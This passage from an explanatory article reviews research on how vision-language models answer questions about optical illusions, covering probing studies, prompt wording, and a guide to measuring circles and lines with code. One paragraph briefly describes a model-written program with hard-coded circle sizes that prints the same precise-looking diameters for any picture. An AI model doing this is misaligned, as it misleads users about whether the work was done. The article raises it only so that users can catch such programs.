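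Some evidence from newer models supports the idea of recall. In a check before his main experiment, Watanabe found that summaries of Claude's reasoning named the illusion and its "typical" answer before the model replied. It is harder to explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini tended to answer "different". This may be because texts about illusions explain that the circles look different but are the same, so a model that recalls such a text could give either answer.

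Memory of famous figures can't explain every illusory answer, however. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a figure that is rare online. A short slanted line sits in a circle at the lower left, and 11 dots run down the right edge. The line points at the top dot, but when 131 people judged which dot it would hit if extended, their average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots, and only six people were right.

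Five models made the same mistake as people, at least as strongly, and answered correctly in 2 of 299 trials. In a separate check, four models never named the figure in 80 attempts, though the commercial models among them readily named the Müller-Lyer figure. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general bias from the way people describe what they see, rather than the answer to one picture.

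Wang and Wang think inherited human bias is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors they studied, because people can be fooled in either direction, depending on the figure, while the models err in only one. The Ebbinghaus circles offer a simpler reason to agree. People who look at the genuine figure say that one circle looks larger, so a model that had only absorbed their impressions would say so too. The answer "the same" comes from textbooks, which give the measured result. Models may learn from both sources, relying mostly on the textbook answer for famous figures and more on human impressions for obscure ones.

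### Evidence from inside the models

Behavioural tests can't show whether the size difference is lost in the image encoder or left unused later. With open models, researchers can examine the network itself, often with a linear probe, which is a simple formula fitted to the network's internal numbers to predict some property of the image. If the formula also works on images it was not fitted to, the internal numbers encode that property in an easily readable form.

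In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the information about the line's angle and the correct dot reached the language model, but the answer didn't reflect it. Watanabe and colleagues fitted probes to the model with 68 variants of their figure. From the encoder's output, a probe recovered the angle of the line to within 2.23 degrees on average. It was almost as accurate after the step that merges neighbouring vectors, the last stage before the language model. Probes could also identify the correct dot with an error of 0.71 dots, while the model's own answers were off by 4.22 dots when it counted from the top and 5.60 when it counted from the bottom.

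They then used the logit lens, which estimates the word the model would produce if it stopped after a given layer. The digit "1", for the correct top dot, became the leading candidate around layers 35 to 45 of 64. In later layers "5" replaced it, but only when the model had to complete a sentence about where the line would hit.

It looks as if the model found the correct answer and then overwrote it before responding. But the correct answer was always dot 1, and "1" is also a natural first guess for any numbered list, so the early "1" may have been only a default guess. Watanabe and colleagues call for figures in which the correct dot lies in the middle. The probe results don't have this weakness, since they come from lines at many angles.

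Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested how ten open models answer when memory and vision conflict. They showed the models pictures of familiar things in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and asked about the colour. Depending on the model, the models favoured the colour shown over the usual one in 58% to 96% of the 493 pictures, so they favoured the remembered answer much less often than GPT-5 did on illusions.

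To test whether the failures came from poor vision, researchers measured how far each model's internal state for the blue banana differed from its state for a yellow one. In eight of the ten models, the size of this difference changed by no more than 10% between cases where the model answered "blue" and cases where it answered "yellow". Probes could also read the colour from early layers about equally well in both cases, so the models had encoded the blue even when they answered "yellow".

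An intervention showed that this visual information affects the answer. The researchers copied the internal numbers a model computed for the normal picture into its run on the altered one. In the nine models they tested this way, the answer switched from the visible colour to the usual one in 60% to 84% of cases. Nearly all of the effect came from replacing the numbers at the image positions rather than the text positions. Adjusting early layers to push models towards the visible colour raised accuracy by at most 3.8%.

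Other studies reach similar conclusions about other properties. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked models about the colour, material and shape of objects. They estimate that the needed evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of a LLaVA model's errors and 70.0% of a Qwen model's. Their conservative estimates, which allow for imperfect probes, are 77.5% and 61.0%. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) examines how models judge the slant of a textured surface, and its probes of four encoders place the bottleneck where the encoder passes its output to the language model.

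But encoders don't keep everything in a form that probes can read. In *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2026), probes for the direction of an arrow did little better than chance at every layer. Even if probes can read colour or slant, they may not be able to read the sizes of two circles.

A successful probe can also mislead. *CueClash* (2026) reports a probe that predicts the relative depth of objects from the middle of a small Qwen model with an *R*² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect (this *R*² is unrelated to the illusion multiplier). The same kind of probe reaches 0.87 when given only the objects' flat measurements in the picture, so most of its success doesn't require the model to understand depth. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), which studies comparisons between images, cites a related warning that probes can exaggerate how much a model uses a picture unless researchers also test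 them with the picture removed.

Evidence about size is weaker. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested altered sizes, but their pictures came from the dataset introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), where "size" means commonly known relative sizes, such as strawberries being larger than flies. They also treat those results with caution, because agreement fell to between 48% and 54% when they changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", which suggests that the models were responding partly to the keyword.

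Sun and colleagues looked most closely at the circles themselves, plotting how Qwen2.5-VL-72B represents altered size illusions internally, including the Ebbinghaus figure. Pictures altered at different strengths fell into clearly separate groups. The model's representations therefore differed between the pictures, though a plot can't show whether they encoded the difference as one of size. The same model got only 6% of the altered Ebbinghaus figures right, and 16% of their controls. Sun and colleagues attribute the Qwen models' errors to weak vision, but if the groups are separated partly by the size of the circles, part of the problem is that the model fails to use information its encoder has already captured.

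## Questions about what is there and questions about how it looks

A user can ask which circle is larger or which one looks larger. For the genuine Ebbinghaus figure, a model can take both answers, "they are equal" and "the right one looks larger", from a textbook. For the drawing with circles of 100 and 90 pixels, neither answer would account for the left circle being wider.

### Eight wordings for the same picture

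Watanabe tested how much the wording changes the answer. He drew 25 illusions in three versions: the normal figure, a reversed figure whose inducers favour the other answer, and a control. Each version has four drawings that differ in colour, size and position, making 300 in total. For 13 of the illusions, the model chooses one of two sides or "same". The other 12 have yes-or-no questions, such as whether some lines look parallel.

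He asked about every picture in eight ways. For a Müller-Lyer figure whose top line looks longer, they run as follows:

| Step | Information in the prompt | Question |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | the bottom line is slightly longer (false) | which looks longer? |
| 0 | none | which looks longer? |
| 1 | a warning not to be fooled by appearances | which looks longer? |
| 2 | none | which is actually longer? |
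| 3 | the picture is an illusion | which looks longer? |
| 4 | it is an illusion of length | which looks longer? |
| 5 | the name of the illusion | which looks longer? |
| 6 | the lines are the same length (true) | which looks longer? |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered in one word, without tools. Each ran both with and without thinking, which is reasoning the model writes before it answers. With three paraphrases of each wording and 16 repeats, the models gave 460,800 answers in total.

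Counting illusory answers is not enough, because a model that likes to answer "top" would often seem to fall for the illusion. For the two-sided illusions, Watanabe therefore used a direction measure, *D*. It is the share of answers that name the illusory side, out of all answers that name either side:

*D* = illusory side / (illusory side + other side)

Suppose a model answers 100 times about a normal Ebbinghaus figure, where the right circle looks larger, and 100 times about the reversed one, where the left circle does. On the normal figure it answers "right" 60 times, "left" 10 times and "same" 30 times. On the reversed figure it answers "left" 50 times, "right" 20 times and "same" 30 times. It names the illusory side 110 times and the other side 30 times, so *D* = 110 / 140 = 0.79. A model that always answers "right" would name the illusory side in one figure and the other side in the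 reversed figure, which gives 0.5. "Same" answers don't count, so *D* measures the direction of the errors but not their frequency.

The table shows the results for the four settings. The value of *D* for Sonnet without thinking is an average over the 13 two-sided illusions.

| Setting | Illusory answers, physical question | Illusory answers after the truth | *D* after the truth | Correct on controls with a real 10% difference |
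|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 77% |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 100% |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 99% |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 100% |

The physical question almost eliminated illusory answers. The appearance questions brought them back, even when the prompt had just stated that the targets were equal. Naming the illusion did not reduce illusory answers; only the warning not to be fooled did, mostly in the settings with thinking.

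The question at step 6, "Even so, which line looks longer?", encourages the model to name one of the two sides, which may inflate the share of illusory answers. This wording can't by itself explain a *D* of 0.85, because a model that picked sides at random would score 0.5. On the Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer figures, Sonnet's *D* was 1.00 with and without thinking, so whenever it named a side, it named the one that looks larger to people. On the Ponzo figure, its *D* stayed at about 0.5. Haiku's *D* without thinking was close to 0.5 on average, so its choice of side mostly did not follow the inducers.

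The false statement at step −1 is a harder test. Sonnet usually named the side the statement favoured on control images but the illusory side on the illusions, so the picture influenced it more than a claim it otherwise tended to accept. The step is less informative about Haiku without thinking, which named the side opposite the statement in 69% of its side answers on control images. Watanabe thinks Haiku read "even so" as a contrast. The false statement always favours the side opposite the illusion, so that habit alone would produce illusory answers.

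### Whether the physical question makes a model look

Watanabe's results don't show that adding the word "actually" is enough to get a correct answer about what is there, because the targets are equal in all of his illusion images. Reversing a figure moves the inducers but leaves the targets unchanged. A model that answers "same" whenever it recognises an illusion would therefore get the physical question right every time.

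Only some of the control images contain real 10% differences. Watanabe also reports the results on those images for the neutral question, which asks how the picture looks. These results show that the models could detect the difference, but not that they would report it when asked what is actually there. The study includes no altered Ebbinghaus figure, so it doesn't show whether these models still make the error in the opening example.

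Shinozaki and colleagues asked both questions about altered pictures, but they used models from 2024. The table compares each model's correct answers to the two questions, on the 21 pictures they selected for one model and the 17 they selected for the other.

| Model | Altered, physical question | Altered, appearance question | Control, physical question | Control, appearance question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
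| GPT-4o | 3 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 11 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0 of 17 | 16 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 17 of 17 |

The control columns are surprising because without inducers both questions have the same answer. Claude 3.5 chose correctly every time when asked how the picture appears, but only twice when asked what it actually shows. It could evidently detect the difference, so the physical question itself seems to have caused the errors, perhaps because people rarely ask what is "actually" the case unless appearances are misleading.

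If newer models share this habit, some of their near-perfect scores on Watanabe's physical question may come from reacting to the word "actually" rather than from comparing the targets. A simple check would be to ask the physical question about his control images in which the targets really differ.

Asking about appearance is no more reliable. It worked well on these altered pictures because their inducers exaggerate the real difference, so the circle that famously looks larger really is larger. If large rings surrounded the larger circle, as in the opening example, a model relying on the remembered appearance would choose the wrong circle.

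People behaved in nearly the opposite way to GPT-4o. On 37.5% of the genuine illusions, the most common human answer was right about the appearance but wrong about the physical fact, especially for colours. On the altered pictures, the most common answer was never wrong. This is what one would expect if people answer from what they see.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a remembered answer causes the error, telling the model to disregard it might help. Sun and colleagues tried this on the 11 size and length illusions in VI-Probe. They added instructions to judge "exclusively on direct visual perception of the image", set aside world knowledge and typical patterns, and then weigh "equal" and "not equal" against what the model sees. As before, a response counts as correct only if the model answers both opposite questions correctly.

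The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with the instructions for four of the 15 models. The averages are calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Originals | Altered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.35 → 14.05 | 1.98 → 65.95 | 50.2 → 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.69 → 58.68 | 22.98 → 51.24 | 50.3 → 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.33 → 38.84 | 41.07 → 63.97 | 50.7 → 51.4 |
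| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.57 → 38.02 | 17.36 → 30.66 | 14.5 → 34.3 |

GPT-5 gained 63.97 points on altered images and lost 84.30 on originals. A model could get this kind of result by answering "different" to anything that resembles an illusion, without comparing the circles. A test with only altered images would have shown only the gain. A real fix has to make the answer depend on the targets, which should produce high accuracy on both kinds of image.

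GPT-5 is further from this with the instructions than without them. If its paired answers were consistent, it called the targets different in about 86% of the pictures where they were equal and in 66% of those where they differed. On this evidence, the instructions replaced one error with another, and a user who didn't know which kind of picture they had would learn nothing useful from the answer "different".

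Sun and colleagues are more optimistic about the result. They describe a switch between retrieval and visual analysis, and take the 65.95% as proof that GPT-5 has enough visual ability once its memory is suppressed. The original illusions are hard to reconcile with this account, because visual analysis of two equal circles should find them equal. GPT-5 did find this in every control picture with equal targets, under the same instructions, so the instructions made it call equal targets different only when the inducers were present.

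The instructions may have turned a question about the targets' physical properties into one about how they look. "Direct visual perception" is an odd way to ask for a measurement, and the targets in a genuine illusion look different, so "different" is the answer that best fits their appearance. GPT-5 could have given that answer because the illusion misled it as it misleads people, or because it recalled that textbooks say the targets look different. In both cases it would fail on the original illusions and do better on altered images, as it did.

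Three small Qwen models improved on both kinds of image, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the models' weak memory of illusions. Their averages were still below 43%, less than a model would get by consistently giving the same verdict on every image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B may have improved partly because it contradicted itself less. With the instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average of all 15 models, at 55%.

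### Guide lines and edited pictures

Sun and colleagues also drew guide lines over the pictures, such as alignment marks and measuring grids. This is closer to what a person with a ruler would do, but it mostly pushed the models back towards the textbook answer. Accuracy rose on originals for 13 of the 15 models and fell on altered images for 13. (The paper's text gives 12 for altered images, but its table shows 13.) Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 60% to 64% on originals and from 41% to 23% on altered images. GPT-5 scored 100% on originals and 0.17% on altered images.

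Sun and colleagues think the lines work as another cue to the famous figure. That seems plausible, since explanations of illusions often include a second copy of the picture with lines added to show that the targets are equal. A model trained on many such pictures could answer that the targets are equal because lines are present, without checking where they fall.

Visual aids can help when they do more of the comparison for the model. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that used Claude Opus 4.6 on pictures of seven illusion types. For the Ebbinghaus figure, the software keeps only the orange pixels, mirrors the left half of the picture and lays it over the right half. If the circles differ in size, a ring appears at the edge, and the prompt includes instructions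 for reading it. In the official test of 630 pictures, the system used a majority vote over five answers and got 98.57% of the original images and 82.38% of the altered ones right.

Unlike the VI-Probe instructions, this system did well on both kinds of image. It removes the rings, so the picture no longer resembles the famous illusion, and it turns a comparison of two sizes into a search for an edge. The software does most of the comparing before the model gives the final answer.

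Prompts without such editing scored much lower. On a small sample, Zha and colleagues report 62.75% accuracy for the plain question, 68.63% with a request for step-by-step reasoning and 98.41% for their full system. The sample reportedly has 63 pictures, but the scores of the simpler methods match whole numbers of correct answers out of 51, so the methods may not all have been tested on the same pictures.

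How much the prompts contributed to the full system is also unclear, because the last development step added new prompts and the vote together, raising the official score from 73.10% to 90.48%. The Müller-Lyer prompt includes an instruction to answer "not equal" only if the difference is "truly dramatic". This biases the model towards the textbook answer as openly as the VI-Probe instructions bias it away, and it would lead to wrong answers when the lines differ only subtly.

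### Colours that people and models both misjudge

The two questions are easier to separate for colour, because the stored pixel values determine what is physically there. *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes* (Mao, Tang and Suhr, 2024) introduces RCID, a dataset of 19,000 images, half of which contain an illusion. The images look like photographs, and models can't have memorised them because they are new. In some, two patches of the same colour look different because one has a brighter background. In others, dark stripes make the patches look different. A third type places a colour filter over a photograph, so that a uniform can look red without containing any red pixels.

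Mao and colleagues had five people judge each image and kept it as an illusion only if most of the five were deceived. They then asked models about the colours both "based on pixel values" and "based on human perception". The open models had first received extra training on pictures without illusions, because many models compare colours poorly. GPT-4o and Gemini, which had no such training, did only slightly better than guessing at comparing colours, even when there was no illusion.

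After the training, the open models answered more than 75% of the questions about ordinary images correctly but did much worse on the illusions. Many of their errors matched human errors, but others matched neither the pixels nor human perception. The wording of the question made little difference. On the background illusions, LLaVA-1.5 gave the answer that fits the pixels 35.4% of the time when asked about pixels and 32.4% when asked about people.

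Mao and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 on illusions with both kinds of question. On the same type of illusion, it now gave the pixel answer to 83.9% of the pixel questions and the human answer to 79.0% of the perception questions. A model can therefore learn to distinguish the two, and Watanabe's results suggest that recent Claude models have done so for many famous figures. But the training and test pictures were of the same artificial types, so the result doesn't show that the skill would carry over to circles and lines.

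### The dispute about perception

A model that gives human-like answers may be fooled by the picture, or it may only have learned what people say about it. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) made an early case for the first view in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*. They asked models to locate objects by descriptions that are true only of how the picture looks, such as "the smaller orange ball" when both balls are equal. The largest version of Unified-IO chose as people do in 44.5% of cases, counting only those where it did so in both the original picture and a version with the objects swapped. In another family of models, the attention weights were higher on the ball that looks smaller, and became nearly even when the researchers removed the surrounding circles.

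Within each family, larger models tended to be more human-like. But when asked directly whether two objects were the same, the models as a group shared the illusion in 15.6% of cases and missed it in 35.4%. In most of the remaining cases, they couldn't tell that two identical objects were identical even without an illusion.

RCID adds evidence that is hard to explain by models remembering answers from textbooks. The background illusion fooled people and LLaVA-1.5 more often when the patch and its background were close in colour, and more stripes made the stripe illusion stronger for both. Mao and colleagues also trained image-only networks to choose the darker of two rectangles. These networks were more than 95% accurate on ordinary drawings but less accurate on illusions. Their training pictures left out the cases in which the background misleads people, so they may have learned to use the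 background as a shortcut, which would still be a visual bias rather than a remembered answer.

A new photograph doesn't always rule out an answer from memory, though. Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* describes an informal test by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He put a blue filter over an unpublished photograph of sashimi, and GPT-4V called the fish pink, as people do. The model may have based its answer on the surrounding colours, or it may have relied on a learned association between sashimi and pink, much as some models call a blue banana yellow.

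A similar doubt applies to Watanabe's strongest results. Reversing the inducers rules out a fixed answer, but a model could still score *D* = 1.00 without misjudging any size, by finding the small rings and applying the rule that the circle inside them looks larger. Telling the model the truth about the sizes wouldn't change its answer, since that doesn't contradict a rule about appearance. So although an illusion that persists after correction points to vision in people, in a model it could come from what it has learned about how people describe the figure. Watanabe grants that his data can't distinguish these explanations.

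Recognition is the likelier explanation for figures such as the Kanizsa triangle, where the models gave the same answers for the controls as for the illusions. The evidence for the rotating snakes is mixed. The models also reported rotation in a control that looks still to people, but when Sonnet with thinking named a direction for the real illusion, 99% of its answers matched the direction people see. Haiku gave the same direction regardless of the picture. Sonnet's report of movement may come from knowing the figure, and its choice of direction from the order of light and dark in the drawing.

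The effect of thinking is also ambiguous. Haiku's answers followed the inducers much more closely when it could reason first, which suggests that the illusion did not arise in its vision alone. But Sonnet's answers followed the inducers without thinking, and Haiku was also worse at seeing real differences when it did not think.

A sharper test for the Ebbinghaus circles would use the method psychologists use on people. An experimenter would gradually enlarge the circle that looks smaller, asking at each step which circle looks larger, until the model switched to the enlarged one. If the rings distort the model's estimate of size, it should switch at a consistent size difference, and at a smaller difference when the rings are weaker. A model that applies the textbook rule would have no particular reason to switch at that point.

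## Measuring the picture with code

A program that counts orange pixels gets the same count whether large circles, small circles or nothing surrounds them, so the illusion can't affect the count. The program can still give a wrong answer by counting the wrong pixels or treating a tiny difference as meaningful.

### From an image file to two diameters

A loaded image is a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. The program lists the main colours in the grid, which in the opening example are white, grey and orange. It then keeps only the pixels closer to orange than to white or grey, which removes the grey rings.

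Next, the program groups the orange pixels into objects. It labels one pixel 1, spreads that label to neighbouring orange pixels until there are none left, and starts again from an unlabelled orange pixel with the label 2. Pixels with the same label belong to the same object, as Data Carpentry's programming lesson *Connected Component Analysis* explains. Scikit-image, a free Python library for image analysis, has functions for labelling and measuring objects.

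Some groups are only specks. In a scikit-image documentation example using a photograph of coins, the first group has 7,741 pixels and the second has 42, so a program that measured the first two groups would include a speck. Another scikit-image example removes groups of fewer than 50 pixels from the same photograph before labelling the rest.

The diameter then follows from the area. A circle of diameter *d* has an area of *A* = π(*d*/2)², so *d* = 2·√(*A*/π). In outline, the whole program looks like this:

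```
tolerance = 0.02          # chosen before measuring

image   = load the file as a grid of red, green and blue values
colours = main colours in image            # white, grey, orange
orange  = pixels closer to orange than to any other main colour
regions = groups of touching pixels in orange
regions = regions with at least 500 pixels

if there are not exactly 2 regions:
    stop and report a failure

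for each region, from left to right:
    A = number of pixels in the region
    d = 2 * sqrt(A / pi)

difference = (larger d - smaller d) / larger d

if difference <= tolerance:  answer "same"
otherwise:                   answer with the side that has the larger d
```

The tolerance is the largest difference at which the program still treats two measurements as equal. Without the check for exactly two regions, the program would compare whatever it found, such as one circle and a piece of the caption.

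Calculating a circle's diameter from its area in pixels is more reliable than measuring its widest row. One stray pixel on the edge can make the widest row a pixel longer, but it changes a 100-pixel diameter calculated from the area by less than 0.01 pixels.

### The opening example

Suppose the program finds 7,854 orange pixels on the left and 6,362 on the right. Dividing 7,854 by π gives 2,500, whose square root is the radius, 50 pixels, so the left diameter is 100 pixels. The same steps for 6,362 give 2,025, a radius of 45 and a diameter of 90.

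The difference of 10 pixels is 10% of the larger diameter and 11% of the smaller one, so the left circle is 11% wider than the right. Its area is 23% greater. Since the same two circles give all these percentages, a tolerance means little unless the program also specifies what it is a percentage of. For small differences, the percentage difference in area is about twice the percentage difference in diameter, so a program that compares areas needs a tolerance about twice as large.

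With a tolerance of 2%, the program reports that the left circle is larger. Small errors at the edges don't change this result. Even if the program measured the left circle as one pixel too narrow and the right one as one pixel too wide, it would get 99 and 91 pixels, which still differ by 8%.

### A difference of one pixel

The answer is much less reliable when the true diameters are 100 and 99 pixels. Drawing software usually smooths a circle's outline by blending orange and white in the border pixels, so the program needs a rule for which of them count as orange. Moving the edge outwards by half a pixel all the way round adds one pixel to the larger circle's diameter and about 157 pixels to its area, slightly more than the 156-pixel difference between the two circles' true areas.

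The table shows what happens if a strict rule moves each edge inwards by half a pixel and a generous rule moves it outwards by the same amount.

| Pixels that count as orange | Left diameter | Right diameter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only solid orange | 99 | 98 | left larger by 1.01% |
| At least half orange | 100 | 99 | left larger by 1.00% |
| Any trace of orange | 101 | 100 | left larger by 0.99% |
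| Strict rule on the left, generous rule on the right | 99 | 100 | right larger by 1.00% |

In the first three rows, both circles have the same edge error, so it barely affects the comparison. If the rule adds *e* pixels to each diameter, the difference is (100 + *e*) − (99 + *e*), which is still one pixel. The percentage changes slightly because the program divides by the larger diameter, which now includes *e*. Different errors on the two circles can reverse the verdict, as in the last row. The errors could differ if one circle has a dark outline or lies on a darker background.

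Because the errors cancel, the program can compare two circles more precisely than it can measure either one. If it reports widths of 101 and 100 pixels, both numbers may be off even though the one-pixel difference is correct.

The verdict still depends on the tolerance. At 0.5%, the first three rows all give "left is larger", and at 2% they all give "same". At exactly 1%, the strict rule gives "left is larger" and the generous rule gives "same". Whoever writes the program should fix the tolerance before seeing the measurements, because a model that chooses it afterwards can call almost any small difference negligible and give the textbook answer.

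The tolerance has to be larger than the program's error and smaller than the differences that matter to the user. A tolerance of 2% is usually small enough for an illusion with an alteration that people should notice easily, but it might be far too large for comparing two machine parts.

### Lines, angles and colours

**Length.** For the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo figures, the program finds the two ends of each target line and calculates the distance between them. If the ends are at (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂), the length is √((*x*₂ − *x*₁)² + (*y*₂ − *y*₁)²).

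The fins of a Müller-Lyer figure can distort the measurement, because they touch the shaft and often have the same colour, so the grouping step joins them to it. If two 300-pixel shafts have 60-pixel fins at 45 degrees, the spreading fins extend about 42 pixels beyond each end of their shaft, while the arrowhead fins fold back over theirs. A program that measures each connected figure from end to end gets about 385 pixels for the first and 300 for the second. This error is in the same direction as the illusion, and a user who trusts the program would conclude that one shaft is about 85 pixels longer than the other.

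Ready-made measurements also need some care. The "major axis length" in scikit-image is the length of an ellipse whose pixels are spread out to the same degree as the object's, not the length of the object itself. For a thin straight line, it is about 15% too long, or 346 pixels instead of 300. It can still be used to compare two such lines, because it overstates both by the same factor.

**Parallel lines.** For the Zöllner figure, the program fits a straight line to each target line and subtracts one angle from the other. Moving one end of a 600-pixel line by a pixel changes its angle by about 0.1 degrees, so the tolerance for calling the lines parallel should be larger than that.

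The short slanted strokes that cross the targets can skew the fit. RANSAC (random sample consensus) deals with this by fitting a line to a few randomly chosen pixels and counting how many others lie close to it. After many attempts, it keeps the line with the most pixels close to it and refits it to those pixels alone. In an example from the scikit-image documentation, 46 of 50 points lie around an ellipse centred at (20, 30), and the other four lie far away. An ordinary fit puts the centre at (72, 75), but RANSAC puts it at (20, 30).

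The way the library reports angles can also mislead. It measures an object's orientation from the vertical and gives a result between −90 and 90 degrees, so the scale jumps from one end to the other at horizontal. Two nearly horizontal lines can measure 89.9 and −89.9 degrees. Subtracting these gives 179.8 degrees, although the lines are only 0.2 degrees apart.

In the Poggendorff figure, a rectangle interrupts a diagonal line. The program fits a line to the left segment, extends it across the rectangle and measures how far the right segment lies above or below it. The wider the gap, the more an error in the angle throws off this measurement. If one end of a 150-pixel segment is off by a pixel, the extended line misses by about 1.3 pixels after crossing a 200-pixel gap. Longer visible segments make the result more reliable.

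To compare the grey or colour of two patches, the program averages the red, green and blue values inside each one and compares the averages. In a clean drawing, equal patches have exactly the same values, though a model can still misread them.

Edge errors matter more for colour than for size because the two patches usually have different backgrounds. Suppose two grey squares, each 100 pixels wide with a value of 128, lie on backgrounds of 28 and 228. If the outermost pixels are an even mixture of patch and background, the averages are 126 and 130. The program then reports that the square on the dark background is darker, while people see it as lighter, although the two squares are the same grey. Leaving out a margin of a few pixels inside each patch prevents the measurement error.

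### Where the measurement breaks

The grey rings in the opening example were easy to remove because the targets were orange. If every circle is blue, the program finds the targets and all the inducers as separate regions. Picking the two largest regions doesn't help, since some inducers may be larger than the targets. The program has to use the layout instead, for example by choosing the circle in the middle of each ring.

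Shapes of the same colour are harder to separate when they touch. If a 100-pixel target touches a 40-pixel inducer, the grouping step treats them as one object with an area of about 9,111 pixels, and the formula gives a diameter of 108. Low solidity can be a sign of this error. Solidity is scikit-image's term for the share of an object's convex outline that the object fills, where the outline is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the object. A circle fills nearly all of its outline, but two equal circles that touch fill only 88% of theirs.

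Circles drawn as outlines cause another error, because the program counts only the pixels of the line. If the outlines are three pixels thick, circles 100 and 90 pixels wide are measured as about 34 and 32 pixels wide, which reduces the 10% difference to 5%. The program needs to fill in the circles before counting the pixels.

Compression and screenshots mostly affect the edges and the colours. JPEG files often store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, so some orange can leak into the white around a circle. A program that looks for one exact shade of orange may miss much of the circle, so the pseudocode accepts the nearest main colour instead. A screenshot may also include buttons or text in the target's colour, and the check for two regions will catch some of these cases.

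Shrinking a picture keeps its proportions but leaves fewer pixels to measure. Vo and colleagues made each drawing in three sizes, with the longer side at 384, 768 or 1,152 pixels. A circle 100 pixels wide in the largest version is about 33 wide in the smallest, so an error of one pixel grows from 1% of its width to about 3%. Stretching a picture in only one direction changes the areas of two circles by the same factor, so they can still be compared, but it changes the length of a vertical line relative to a horizontal one.

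Two objects of the same size can have different widths in pixels in a photograph, because an object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. If someone photographs a printed Ebbinghaus figure at an angle, with one circle 50 centimetres from the lens and the other 55, the nearer circle appears 10% wider even if the two are equal on paper. The program can correct for this if the picture shows something of known shape, such as the four corners of the page. If the objects' distances are unknown, the program can't determine which is larger by counting pixels.

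A program with typed-in values, like Gemini's for the wrenches, is harder to catch because it runs without errors and its output looks precise. If it contains `left_radius = 50` and `right_radius = 50`, it reports two diameters of 100 pixels for any picture.

A measurement can also mislead when only part of it comes from the image. Suppose the model guesses where the circles are and has the program count the orange pixels inside a 90-pixel box around each one. The box cuts four slivers off the larger circle, so the diameter calculated from its pixel count is about 96 pixels instead of 100. This reduces the measured difference between the circles from 10% to 6%.

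A user can test for typed-in sizes by erasing one circle from the picture and running the program again. A program that finds the circles will report only one, while a program with typed-in sizes will print the same two diameters as before.

### Checking the program on drawings of known size

To check whether the program measures correctly, a tester has to run it on pictures whose true sizes are known. Pyllusion, the software that Vo and colleagues adapted for their test, can draw such pictures. Makowski, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *A Parametric Framework to Generate Visual Illusions Using Python*, explain that it keeps the description of an illusion separate from the finished picture. The description is a list of numbers that includes the size and position of every part, so a tester can look up the right answer.

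This command draws an Ebbinghaus figure like the opening example, with the left target 11.1% wider than the right:

```
pyllusion.Ebbinghaus(illusion_strength=1, difference=0.111).to_image()
```

A positive `illusion_strength`, as used here, makes the rings counteract the real difference, while a negative value would make them exaggerate it. The `difference` parameter is a fraction of the right circle's size, which is the smaller one here, but the pseudocode divides by the larger circle's size, so the correct output for this drawing is 10%.

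The table lists the true values that a tester can look up, based on RealityBending's *Functions*, the Pyllusion documentation.

| Illusion | What `difference` controls | True values in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus | size of the left target relative to the right | sizes of both inner circles |
| Müller-Lyer, Ponzo | length of the upper line relative to the lower | lengths and endpoints of both lines |
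| Zöllner | tilt of the two lines towards each other, in degrees | endpoints of both lines |
| Poggendorff | height of the right segment relative to the left | endpoints of both segments |
| Simultaneous contrast | difference in grey between the two rectangles | red, green and blue values of both rectangles |

The tester can start with equal targets by setting `difference` to zero, drawing the figure with many different rings and noting the largest difference the program reports. That difference is all measurement error, so the tolerance has to be at least that large. The tester can then add real differences of 1%, 2% and so on to find the smallest one the program detects reliably.

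Another useful test is to keep `difference` fixed while changing `illusion_strength`. The rings change but the targets keep their proportions, so the measured difference should stay the same. If it changes with the rings, the program is counting some of the rings' pixels. This test would expose the mistake with the Müller-Lyer fins.

The true values also need checking. The documentation gives a circle's size as its diameter, but Makowski and colleagues refer to the targets' area in the caption for a similar figure, the Delboeuf illusion. With `difference=1`, the left target should be twice as wide as the right if size means diameter, but only 1.41 times as wide if it means area. Drawing and measuring one such figure would show which reading is correct, so that the program isn't wrongly blamed for the discrepancy.

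Angles raise a similar problem. According to RealityBending, positions run from −1 to 1 horizontally and vertically, but the default picture is 800 pixels wide and 600 high. One unit may therefore be longer horizontally than vertically, so an angle calculated directly from endpoint coordinates can differ from the angle in the picture. Drawing a square picture avoids this.

Watanabe has released the code for his 25 illusions. It also draws each figure from a list of settings, and uses a fixed random seed so that every drawing is repeatable. The code produces matching controls too, which help to locate faults in a measuring program. If the program measures the targets correctly in a control but not in the illusion, it is probably failing to separate the targets from the inducers. If it fails on both, the fault is more likely in the colour rule or the formula.

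Generated drawings are cleaner than most pictures that users upload. Pyllusion smooths the edges of its circles by default, so its drawings test the colour rule, but they contain no compression errors, captions or perspective. A tester can make one change at a time, such as saving a drawing as a JPEG, shrinking it or tilting it by a known amount, and see which change first pushes the error past the tolerance.

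## Whether models use their tools, and what accuracy tools add

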